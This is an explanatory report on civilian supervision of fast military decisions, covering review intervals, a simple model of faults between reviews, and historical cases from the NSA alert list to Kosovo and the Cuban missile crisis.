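# Civilian supervision of time-critical military decisions and the limits of periodic review

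## Who supervises military decisions, and how little time some decisions allow

Civilian control of the military is the principle that political authorities, not officers, decide whether a state uses force and for what ends. In a democracy, authority runs from voters to a legislature and a head of government, then to a defence minister, and then to military commanders. In this report, a civilian supervisor is an elected or appointed political authority, or a delegate of one, with the right to direct, stop or punish military action. Most supervisors work at intervals, through committee meetings, annual departmental reports and ministerial approval of plans, but some of the decisions they answer for are made in minutes or seconds.

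Most of the figures that follow are from the United States, because Congress writes its reporting deadlines into public law. Congress and the president are the military's civilian supervisors. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), most legal experts think the Constitution gives Congress authority over how the military is structured, maintained and equipped, and the president authority over tactical decisions and the custody of weapons. The division between these powers is not always clear.

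Civilian supervisors know less than the commander does. The commander has sensors, trained staff and one problem to work on, while the supervisor has many problems and hears mostly what subordinates pass upward. Harry Truman first heard of the atomic bomb project on becoming president in April 1945. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of American nuclear launch authority, reviews the documents he then read. A memorandum by General Leslie Groves, the project's director, told him that planners had always expected the target to be Japan and that the first elements of the bomber unit were about to leave for their overseas base. In July Groves drafted the order to drop the bomb, which the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved. Knight-Boyle thinks the papers support historians who hold that Truman inherited the decision more than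 he made it, though she adds that he could have stopped the bombings and chose not to. Civilian control held formally, since the Secretary of War was a civilian, but the plan was already under way when Truman learned of it, and the people who described it to him were the ones who had made it.

### Decision time and review period

Decision time is the time between learning that a decision is needed and the last moment when it can still take effect. It is shorter than the event, often much shorter.

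In February 2024, during attacks on Red Sea shipping by Yemen's Houthi movement, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of U.S. Central Command, told CBS how little time a destroyer captain has to respond to a missile. According to The Palestine Chronicle's account of the interview, he said that a missile hits about 75 seconds after launch and that the captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. The crew needs the remaining time to detect the missile, work out whether it is inbound and get an interceptor to it. These numbers are one admiral's estimate, and other accounts support only their order of magnitude. CBS News wrote in its own report on the interview that crews have "only seconds" to choose whether to engage and with what, and Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported much the same of the destroyer USS Carney.

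A president warned of a nuclear attack has only slightly more time to decide. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine closer to shore perhaps half that. An early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to judge whether the missile is real, according to Welna (2017), a radio reporter. After subtracting the time needed for assessment, communication and the mechanical steps of launching, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes.

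Those 10 minutes are partly a matter of policy, because they apply only if the president wants to fire back before the incoming warheads land. American submarines might survive an attack, so a president could wait and retaliate afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations describes proposals for doing this, and others meant to give the president more "decision time". The destroyer captain can't wait, because the missile would hit the ship.

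The time available for other decisions varies. A mobile rocket launcher spotted by a drone may remain a target for a minute or an afternoon before it drives under cover or into a crowded street. Software that responds automatically to a computer intrusion leaves no time for human decisions during the event, so the last human decision comes earlier, when someone sets the software's limits and switches it on.

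Supervision follows different schedules from the decisions themselves. A review period is the interval between two scheduled examinations of decisions, rules or systems. Congress has also set one-off deadlines. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2017) requires the Secretary of Defense to give the congressional defence committees written notice after any "sensitive military operation", and a parallel section covers sensitive operations in cyberspace. The U.S. Congress' *War Powers Resolution* (1973) limits how long a president may keep forces in hostilities that Congress has not authorised. The U.S. Code also requires officials to brief the committees each quarter on the previous quarter's cyber operations. The Secretary must report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according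 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Side by side, the clocks look like this:

| Group | Clock | Length | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | President weighing a nuclear response under missile warning | Under 10 minutes, within a flight of about 30 | Analysts' estimate, reported by the Congressional Research Service |
| Decision | Destroyer captain facing an anti-ship ballistic missile | 9 to 15 seconds, within a flight of about 75 | Cooper's estimate, relayed by The Palestine Chronicle |
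| Decision | Commander with a fleeting ground target | No standard figure; ends when the target hides or mixes with civilians | Follows from the definition |
| Decision | Automated cyber response | None for a human once the software is running | Follows from the definition |
| Supervision | Written notice of a sensitive military operation | Within 48 hours after the operation | Statute, U.S. Code |
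| Supervision | Hostilities without authorisation from Congress | 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal | Statute, U.S. Congress |
| Supervision | Briefing on military cyber operations | Every quarter | Statute, U.S. Code |
| Supervision | Report on lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | Statute, reported by the Congressional Research Service |

Forty-eight hours is more than eleven thousand times as long as the captain's fifteen seconds, but when the 48 hours start matters more than how long they last. Even if Congress cut the deadline for notice to one hour, it would still hear of the operation only after it was over. The 60-day limit is different because it can end an operation that is still going on.

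Lawmakers can also change a review period whenever they like, which nobody can do with a missile's flight time. They created a quarterly briefing on counterterrorism operations in 2013, made it monthly in 2016 and returned it to quarterly in 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

### Delegation, veto and "the loop"

No president can take part in a decision that lasts fifteen seconds, so someone else has to make it. Delegation means giving a subordinate authority to decide within stated limits. Armed forces usually write these limits down as rules of engagement, which are standing orders on when, against what and with whose approval force may be used. Predelegation is the delegation, before a crisis, of authority that a head of government normally keeps. Subordinates may use it if the head of government cannot be reached or there is no time to ask.

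Cooper could decide to shoot at missiles and drones aimed at his ships because this was self-defence, and the Navy did so. Iranian officers were also in Yemen advising the Houthis, but he told CBS News that any US response to that would "obviously end up being a policy decision", which was not his to make.

A veto is the power to stop an action that others have decided on. A supervisor who delegates decisions can keep a veto over them, but can use it only while watching what is being decided.

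The terms for human control of machines reflect the same split. A human "in the loop" starts each action. A human "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that no human starts the action or supervises it. When the human is slow or distracted, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, and the ship may be lost, while a weapon that only allows a veto fires anyway and may hit a friendly aircraft.

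Engineers were using the phrase "in the loop" by 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a U.S. Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop the phrase, partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force is developing to fly with a piloted fighter, whose pilot "calls plays" for them. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general has described a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

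DiNapoli's other, more serious complaint is that "in the loop" sets no threshold for human involvement. An officer who spends an hour on a target and one who clicks "approve" after a second are both in the loop. He would instead judge systems by "meaningful human control", established at several stages of a system's development and use.

He is right that the phrases don't show whether supervision works, though they are still a handy way to describe who acts first. They also leave out the civilian supervisor, because the human they refer to is nearly always an operator or a commander. And the military has been moving away from the stricter "in the loop" arrangement. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command responsible for North American air defence, told the Senate that forces had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide fast enough.

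### Four conditions for supervision to affect a decision

A supervisor can change a particular decision only if they learn of it in time, understand it, have the authority to stop it, and have a working means of doing so.

To learn of an attack in time, a leader needs information good enough to act on, which takes more than an alarm. American satellites detect a missile launch almost at once, but by Knight-Boyle's account, ground radars, the independent second source, detect the missile only about 10 minutes after launch. A president short of time may have to decide before the radar data arrive.

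Decision-makers also need some of the same few minutes to understand the situation. In an independent study of nuclear decision-making requested by Congress, the Institute for Defense Analyses found that different critics shared the worry that a short window may keep a president from making an adequately informed decision. Relying on machines adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. This bias is hard to resist for someone who has two minutes to decide and a display that shows little uncertainty.

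An official can know about a military decision without having the authority to stop it. General Mark Milley, then the president's senior military adviser, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. He would hear of the order and join the conference that authenticated it, but he could not overrule it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could not overrule it either.

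The last condition is the most physical, because American land- and submarine-based nuclear missiles cannot be disarmed or recalled once fired, so no veto is possible after launch. Even when an action can be stopped, stopping it may be slow. Correction time is the time between finding a fault and stopping it from affecting decisions. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency needed 18 minutes to correct the alert by email and 38 to do so by text message, Knight-Boyle reports. This was a civil alert and not a military order, but a real missile from Russia would have landed before the text message went out.

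The conditions do not average out. A well-informed supervisor with full legal authority and no working switch changes nothing about the decision at hand.

However, a minister who could never meet the four conditions for a single shot may meet all of them for the rule under which the captain fires it. The rule takes weeks to write, and the minister can read it and block it with a signature. Much of supervision therefore consists of making the political decision earlier, when there is time for it. The minister gives up knowledge of the particular case, because nobody writing the rule can see what the captain will see on the radar screen when applying it.

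### Three kinds of military AI

AI can weaken any of the four conditions without changing who holds formal authority. Which condition it weakens depends on what happens between the machine's output and the use of force.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". An operator-supervised weapon also selects and engages targets, but a human watches and can stop it. A guided missile that homes in on a target picked by a person belongs to neither group. Weapons that select their own targets put the first and last conditions at risk: somebody must notice a wrong engagement, and the stop command must arrive before the weapon reaches its target.

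A decision-support system sorts information and proposes targets or actions for a human to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. Project Maven, an American programme, used machine learning to flag objects of interest in drone footage for analysts. *Governing Acceleration*, an April 2026 essay in the Oxford Political Review, argues that such systems currently matter more than autonomous weapons because they speed up decisions while leaving commanders and politicians with their formal powers. Its main example is the Israeli military's reported use in Gaza of targeting tools that produce long lists of possible targets for humans to authorise. The essay offers no measurements and relies on other people's investigations for its facts. The mechanism it describes is still plausible, because supervisors who receive more proposals without more time can scrutinise each one less, and so understand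 less of what they are approving.

General AI models are the newest kind. A staff officer can ask a large language model to summarise reports, draft an order or compare three plans, then use the same model an hour later to write a supply request. The first condition is already hard to meet here, because there may be no identifiable decision for a supervisor to learn of. If a summary leaves out the only report that mentioned refugees in a building, the omission can shape an order that a person wrote, signed and believed in.

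The three kinds are different uses of software rather than different types, so the same model can draft memos and rank targets if someone connects it to the right data. Existing rules apply to weapons rather than models. The Pentagon's directive excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace and any system that is not a weapon system, so on its face it does not cover the staff officer's language model, a stand-alone targeting aid or the automated cyber response. DiNapoli identifies a regulatory gap in "target development", the work of finding and vetting targets before anyone decides to strike.

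## What a periodic review can catch: the arithmetic of intervals

A minister who cannot judge each shot can still examine the rule behind it, the map it relies on or a sample of past decisions. The harm a fault does before such a review catches it depends mostly on the number of decisions made in the meantime. A simple model can illustrate the scale of the problem, though its numbers are invented.

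### A model of review and delay

Suppose a headquarters makes r decisions a day. A fault appears, such as a map layer that labels a clinic as a barracks, and from then on it spoils a share q of the decisions. Reviews take place every T days, and correcting a fault takes C days.

The fault is as likely to arise on one day of the interval as on any other. If it arises just after a review, it lasts almost T days before anyone looks, and if it arises just before one, it lasts hardly any time. The average wait is T/2. The fault then does damage for another C days while staff correct it, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is:

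r × q × (T/2 + C)

With 100 decisions a day, a q of 2% and a correction time of three days, the fault spoils two decisions a day.

| Review | Average wait before discovery | Expected spoiled decisions | If the fault arises just after a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 45 days | 96 | 186 |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 36 | 66 |
| Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 13 | 20 |
| Instant detection | None | 6 | 6 |

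Moving from quarterly to weekly review avoids 83 of the 96 spoiled decisions. Instant detection would avoid only seven more, because six decisions are spoiled during the three days that correction takes, regardless of how often reviews happen.

A supervisor can also start from the number of spoiled decisions they are willing to tolerate, N, and work out how often to review:

T ≤ 2 × (N/(r × q) − C)

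If N is 20, a review every 14 days is enough. If N is 5, the formula gives a negative number, which means no review period is short enough. This happens whenever r × q × C is larger than N. The supervisor then has to speed up correction, slow down the decisions or suspend them. Software that raises the pace to 1,000 decisions a day, with the same fault and the same three days to correct it, would spoil 60 decisions even if someone noticed the fault at once.

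The model rests on the optimistic assumption that every review finds the fault. If each review has only a chance p of finding it, the average wait rises to T × (1/p − 1/2). When p is 1/2, a quarterly review takes 135 days on average to find the fault. By then the fault has affected 270 decisions, and it affects six more during correction.

### The same arithmetic in safety engineering

Engineers use almost the same formula for equipment that sits idle until an emergency. A shutdown valve on a storage tank can seize up unnoticed, because it isn't used until the tank is about to overflow. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from a Norwegian university, derives the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that such a device is out of order when needed. Suppose hidden failures arise at a low rate λ and engineers test the device at intervals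 of T. The chance that it has already failed climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so the average is about λT/2.

Repair adds λ times the mean repair time, just as C adds to the wait in the model above. In one of their examples, a safety valve in a subsea well fails about eight times per million hours. With a test every six months, the formula gives a chance of about 1.8% that the valve has failed unnoticed. A repair takes a month because the operator has to hire a rig, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that the valve is out of service.

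The valve formula gives the chance that a safeguard is broken when an emergency occurs, and engineers use it for equipment they need less than once a year. A headquarters makes decisions all day, so the number of bad decisions matters more there.

The slides also explain that repair time adds no risk if the plant is in a safe state during the repair, since a tank that nobody is filling can't overflow. The military equivalent is to suspend the faulty rule or system until someone has corrected it. That is possible for some operations, but a crew under missile attack can hardly switch off its air defence battery for two weeks.

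In the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Army knew of a fault in its Patriot air defence system but did not correct it before an Iraqi Scud missile hit Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February. According to *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, Army officials had received Israeli data two weeks earlier showing that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours without a break. They modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. According to lecture slides from Michigan Tech (2009), the Scud killed 28 soldiers and injured more than 90, and a fix had been available since 16 February. If that date is right, writing the fix took about five days and delivering it took ten. More frequent inspections would not have helped, because the Army had already found the fault.

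### What a clean sample proves

Reviewers rarely have time to read every decision, so they read a sample. Suppose they pick n decisions at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If they find no errors in 300 decisions, the bound is about 1%, which still allows one wrong decision a day at a headquarters that makes 100 decisions a day.

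Sampling works well against common errors. If the 2% fault has been present for a whole quarter, checking 149 decisions at random, only about one in 60, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

Rare errors are harder to rule out. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers need to check 30,000 decisions and find no errors, which takes 300 days of decisions at 100 a day. If the error is a strike on an allied warship, the first one they find is already a disaster. Reviewers also run short of time when software proposes targets faster than people can examine them. After a software update, an error-free sample from the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

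The 3/n bound holds only for random samples. If a unit chooses which files to show reviewers, or if they see only the decisions that left a written record, they can approve hundreds of cases and still learn little about the rest.

Reviewers must also be able to recognise an error. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake will approve it every time, however large the sample. Safety engineers allow for a similar problem. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, add a separate term for failures that are independent of testing, and shortening the test interval does not reduce that term.

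### Ninety-day renewals and a 967-day fault

Both weaknesses appeared in a secret programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. From May 2006 a court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, but to search them only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

The supervisor here was a court rather than a minister, but it also worked at intervals. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *In re production of tangible things*, the court had to re-approve the programme about every 90 days. The Justice Department had to review a sample of the NSA's justifications for its searches at least twice every 60 days, and the agency's own lawyers had to make random spot checks just as often.

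Meanwhile the NSA was comparing incoming records every day with an "alert list" of telephone numbers, most of which had never met the standard. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met it in January 2009. The fault lasted 967 days, from the first authorisation to the day the Justice Department notified the court. In the model, a perfect review every 90 days would have found it within 90 days.

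The judges had been relying on a false description of how the list worked. An NSA lawyer included it in a draft report in August 2006 and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the report was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected the mistake, and the NSA repeated it in every later report. The agency eventually told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The government conceded in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that its descriptions had been inaccurate.

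The other checks were unlikely to find the fault. The NSA's legal office, which made the spot checks, had approved the procedure, so it had little reason to suspect an error. The Justice Department's sample probably missed the comparisons because they ran automatically, without an analyst writing a justification for each one.

More reviewers of the same kind would have added little. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs at least two of its three sensors to work. If a tenth of sensor failures affect all three at once, these shared failures account for about 87% of the risk. The court, the Justice Department and the NSA's lawyers all depended heavily on the same people's understanding of the system, so they were less independent than they appeared.

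Correction was also slow. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records without knowing it. The NSA gave analysts more training and changed the search tool, yet two of them ran searches on 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. The judge concluded that the limits on access had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but barred the NSA from using the data until the court was satisfied with the agency's safeguards.

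### Police patrols and fire alarms

A supervisor need not wait for the next review if someone else reports the fault first. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called scheduled inspection "police patrols" and inspection prompted by complaints "fire alarms". In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lecture slides for an MIT course, Magazinnik explains that legislators on patrol look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. To set up an alarm, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, then wait for complaints.

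McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer "fire alarms" (complaints from people affected by a problem) to "police patrols" (scheduled inspections), and for good reason. Patrols are expensive and mostly examine things that no voter cares about. With alarms, other people do the watching, and the legislator gets credit for fixing a problem that somebody has. On this view, Congress can schedule few inspections without neglecting oversight.

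Later scholars have disputed parts of this. Rachel Potter, a political scientist cited in Magazinnik's slides, objects that agencies respond to oversight procedures and can shape rules in their own favour. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

An alarm replaces T/2 in the model with the time it takes for someone to notice the harm and get a hearing. If a pension payment fails to arrive, that may take a day. The alarm doesn't shorten correction time, and it works only if someone outside the agency can see what went wrong and is free to say so.

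Few people are in a position to complain about a secret military operation. Those it harms are often foreigners with no vote and little access to American courts. After a cyber operation, they may not know who harmed them, or even that they were harmed. Few interest groups follow these issues either. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart counted 25,189 American interest groups in 2008, of which 1,101, or about 4%, were concerned with foreign policy. Intelligence attracts even less support. Reporters struggle to cover secret programmes, and legislators on the intelligence committees can't discuss their work with constituents.

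Even legislators who receive a briefing may be unable to do much with it. According to a commentary by Sanchez, the executive can limit disclosure of the most sensitive programmes to eight senior members, who cannot take notes or seek expert advice. Bendix (2016) finds that only a handful of legislators understood the full extent of domestic surveillance before the 2013 Snowden leak, although the Obama administration had offered all members classified briefings on the essential facts.

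That leaves insiders and the press. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed an earlier programme of secret surveillance in the New York Times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secret Surveillance and the Crisis of Legitimacy* recounts how the outcry led to congressional investigations, new intelligence committees and a surveillance court. That court later renewed the NSA's telephone programme without knowing how it worked, so a review body created after one disclosure failed to catch a later problem.

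Congress nevertheless relies on alarms here. It has more often overseen foreign policy through hearings after a scandal or crisis than through regular patrols, according to Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out*. The prospect of a hearing can still restrain officials in advance, as Zegart points out, though an outsider can't observe or measure that effect.

### Which faults leave time for a review

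Periodic review suits faults that persist. An outdated database or a badly worded rule of engagement keeps producing bad decisions until someone corrects it. A rule is easier to review than the decisions made under it, because correcting the rule corrects every later use of it. Periodic review also suits small, frequent errors, since a modest sample will find them and no single one does great harm.

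After a single irreversible act, there is no later decision for a review to improve. No error is tolerable, so a review can help only if it finds the cause before the act. This is possible when the act results from a fault that develops slowly.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 appears to have been such a case. It killed more than 150 people on the first day of the American air campaign. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials describing a Pentagon inquiry. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, satellite images showed by 2017 that walls separated the school from the military compound next door. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. Reviewers looked at the building again in later years, but nobody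 updated the database, and the correction never reached the targeting staff.

The last safeguard was automatic. The targeting platform issued alerts that old records needed checking, but commanders set them aside to move quickly, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first. Zee News reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At the worked example's 2% error rate, which is not an estimate for this campaign, that pace would mean about 20 wrong targets in a day.

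The public alarm came fast because nobody could hide a destroyed school. Within a week, Reuters reported that American forces were probably responsible, according to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. But the alarm brought little official information. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that on 13 July members of Congress were still asking for the inquiry's findings.

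If someone with the authority to delete entries from the target database had checked fixed sites every year, they would have had several chances to remove the school before the war. On the day itself, removing it depended on whether commanders heeded the alerts.

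## Councils that approve operations from the capital

Political leaders can also insist on approving each operation before it starts. A council in the capital may meet all four conditions for effective supervision, provided the officers in the field wait for its answer. The harm from waiting depends on how much the situation changes in the meantime.

### The Habsburg Court War Council

Emperor Ferdinand I founded a permanent war council of five generals and senior civil servants in Vienna in 1556. It later took the name Hofkriegsrat, or Court War Council, and ran the Habsburg army until 1848. Most of its work was administrative, such as building fortresses, buying supplies and settling pay. It also planned wars, and generals below the rank of generalissimo needed its permission for strategic decisions. Civilian supervision was only partial, because the council's presidents were usually soldiers.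 In the nineteenth century civilians often headed its sections, which Field Marshal Radetzky resented as "despotism".

The speed of couriers limited how quickly the council in Vienna could direct a campaign. If a rider covered 150 kilometres a day, the roughly 800 kilometres to Milan took more than five days, so a general in Lombardy waited at least eleven days for an answer, plus the time the council spent debating. This delay was tolerable during a siege but far too long against an opponent who marched as fast as Frederick the Great.

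The council became notorious for paralysis. The standard example comes from 1799, when the Russian field marshal Alexander Suvorov, who commanded the allied army in Italy, complained that Vienna wanted him to besiege fortresses when he wanted to pursue the French. Tolstoy and Dostoevsky both joked about the council, which helped spread its reputation.

Historians have reasons to doubt this picture. Much of what Suvorov objected to came from the emperor and his foreign minister, Baron Thugut, and Suvorov still drove the French out of most of northern Italy between April and August. In the Seven Years' War, the court in Vienna repeatedly pressed its cautious commander, Count Daun, to attack. Daun and Prince Eugene of Savoy, the leading field commanders of their day, both served as president of the council, so the man running it was sometimes also the general it supposedly hampered. The evidence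 is also thin, and one specialist has called the main history of the council, published in 1949, superficial. The rule that generals had to ask permission is well attested, but its effect on particular campaigns is much less certain.

### Johnson's Tuesday lunches

By the 1960s a message from Washington could reach an air base in minutes, so the time a decision took depended almost entirely on the people making it. During Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the end of October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose the most sensitive targets at the White House, usually after lunch on Tuesdays. According to the air power historian Clodfelter (2015), the regular attendees were the secretaries of defence and state, the national security adviser and the press secretary. No military officer attended regularly until October 1967.

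Johnson feared a wider war. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and he believed that North Vietnam had secret treaties with China and the Soviet Union. Air Force Magazine (2015) reports that he never knew which target might trigger those treaties. His first directive, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, kept the bombing south of the 19th parallel, far from Hanoi.

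Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, traces how targets reached the president. The Navy's carrier force and the Seventh Air Force proposed targets, and the Pacific commander in Hawaii reviewed them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed them again and often left out those they expected the White House to refuse. The civilian staff of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, then reassessed each target separately and raised the military's estimates of civilian casualties and aircraft losses without consulting the officers who had made them. Finally, the State Department checked the list against current peace initiatives.

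The civilian staff could miss why a target mattered because of the method they used. The military wanted to bomb a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year because North Vietnam had about 15,000 trucks on its supply routes and few spare tyres. McNamara's staff pointed out that the factory made only thirty tyres a day, far fewer than any American manufacturer made.

At the lunch, a single sheet for each target listed its military value, the risk to American aircrews, the expected civilian casualties and the danger to foreigners. Everyone graded the target on these four points, someone averaged the grades, and Johnson chose which targets to strike. The group also set details such as the number of aircraft, the time of attack and the route. When it allowed strikes on fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, it told commanders to use experienced pilots, wait for clear skies and approach along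 a single line that avoided populated areas.

The group approved targets a week at a time, and later a month at a time, but a refusal could last much longer. Phuc Yen, North Vietnam's main base for fighter jets, was off limits from July 1965 until 24 October 1967, despite repeated requests from the Joint Chiefs. Delay did more harm when the targets were anti-aircraft missiles, because the North Vietnamese could move them. American forces first detected missile sites in April 1965, but Johnson allowed attacks only after a missile shot down an aircraft in July, and then only on some sites. Pilots also needed photographs proving that a site was occupied, and the missiles were often gone by the time the photographs were available. Parks argues that the weekly target packages even helped the defenders by making it easier to predict where the aircraft would fly.

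The group's lunches lasted about two hours and might cover a dozen subjects besides Vietnam, and nobody took notes. The State Department official responsible for following up the group's decisions had to rely on what the participants chose to tell him. The group existed partly to prevent military operations from clashing with diplomacy, but in December 1966 American aircraft bombed the Hanoi area while diplomats were pursuing a peace contact through Warsaw. William Bundy, a senior State Department official, later implied that the first of these raids had surprised both him and the Secretary of State, who regularly attended the lunches.

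Air commanders blamed the restrictions for the campaign's failure, and Parks thinks the United States would probably have won on better terms if the White House had followed the law of war instead of its own stricter rules. Clodfelter is more convincing. For most of Johnson's presidency, the communist forces in South Vietnam fought so rarely that they needed only 34 tons of outside supplies a day, which seven trucks could carry and which no choice of targets in the North could have cut off. The Navy and Air Force also hampered themselves by dividing North Vietnam into separate zones and competing to fly the most missions.

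In *Johnson and Vietnam*, Ondrék (2022) concludes that the decision process worked as intended even though the war was lost, and that the limits may have kept China out. The second claim is hard to test because nobody knows what China would have done if Johnson had approved the whole list. But avoiding a wider war was one of his aims, and China did not enter the war as it had in Korea.

The lunches also covered less of the bombing than their reputation suggests. By Parks's figures, American aircraft flew 106,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) over North Vietnam in 1966, but only 1,000 were against the 22 fixed targets the White House had approved. On nearly all the rest, pilots searched roads and railways for trucks and other traffic within areas set by Washington. Johnson's group therefore picked the targets for about 1% of the sorties and influenced the rest through general rules.

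### Kosovo and the allied capitals

In 1999 NATO needed the consent of many governments to bomb Yugoslavia. Its 19 members wanted to stop Yugoslav forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. They expected about two days of air strikes, but the campaign lasted 78 days.

NATO's council of ambassadors divided the campaign into phases. The first covered air defences, the second added military targets in and around Kosovo, and the third would have covered targets throughout Yugoslavia. The ambassadors approved the second phase within days but never formally approved the third. Instead, they let NATO's secretary general widen the target list as the campaign went on.

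General Michael Short, the NATO air commander, explains in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets, while he could decide himself whether to attack tanks and other mobile targets. This division suited the time available for each decision, since fixed targets such as bridges could wait for approval. But Short did not want to hunt tanks in Kosovo, because he thought only pressure on the Yugoslav leadership would end the war. Some allies could also refuse a mission from inside the operations centre.

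Approval had no fixed cycle, and the delays are easier to document at the start of the campaign than for single targets. According to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), commanders received no description of the intended result until about day 30, and no formal guidance on how to achieve it until about six weeks in, when more than half the campaign was over. Because targets arrived one at a time and irregularly, planners could not schedule attacks on related targets together. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*, aircrews flew an average of only 48 strike sorties a day in the first week. Total sorties later rose above 600 a day, but that figure includes support flights, so comparing the two overstates the growth.

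Many American officers told GAO that the departures from normal military practice had lengthened the campaign and increased both the damage to Yugoslavia and the risk to aircrews. These officers disliked the restrictions, and there is no way to test how the war would have gone without them. NATO achieved its aims with no allied deaths in combat, and GAO thinks the restrictions may have kept the alliance united. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* likewise finds that alliance politics made the campaign possible but also slowed it. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the approval process should not be treated as simple civilian micromanagement, since much of the trouble came from fighting as a coalition.

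Adding more approvals did not improve the information being reviewed. On 7 May an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency as a target and had its correct street address, but analysts chose the wrong building on the map. The embassy had moved into that building in 1996, but a map updated in 1997 did not show the move. A CIA analyst and staff at the American military headquarters in Europe raised doubts, but these never reached the senior officials who could have stopped the strike. After the bombing, NATO suspended attacks on Belgrade for two weeks. Officials in another capital would probably have approved the target too if they had read the same target sheet, much as the surveillance court kept renewing a programme that its reviewers misunderstood.

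### ExComm, a council in almost continuous session

After American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. It first met on 16 October. At the height of the crisis it met at least daily, which cut the delay between meetings to hours. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, over an immediate air strike.

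ExComm closely controlled the quarantine line. Kennedy let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, pass on 25 October because it was unlikely to be carrying weapons, and the next day the Navy boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter sailing for the Soviets. Ships took hours to reach the line, so the president had time to choose which ones to stop.

Even during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's information was late. On the morning of 24 October 1962, ExComm heard that several Soviet ships had stopped or turned back, apparently just short of a confrontation. Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), worked out from the ships' positions that they had turned round the day before and were hundreds of miles from the quarantine line.

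Frequent meetings also allowed Kennedy to reconsider decisions he had made in advance. On 23 October ExComm agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, the Air Force would bomb the missile site responsible. Four days later a missile shot one down and killed its pilot. Kennedy held off the attack, which could have killed Soviet soldiers while he was negotiating with Moscow. It would also have punished Moscow for the actions of Soviet officers in Cuba who had fired without its permission.

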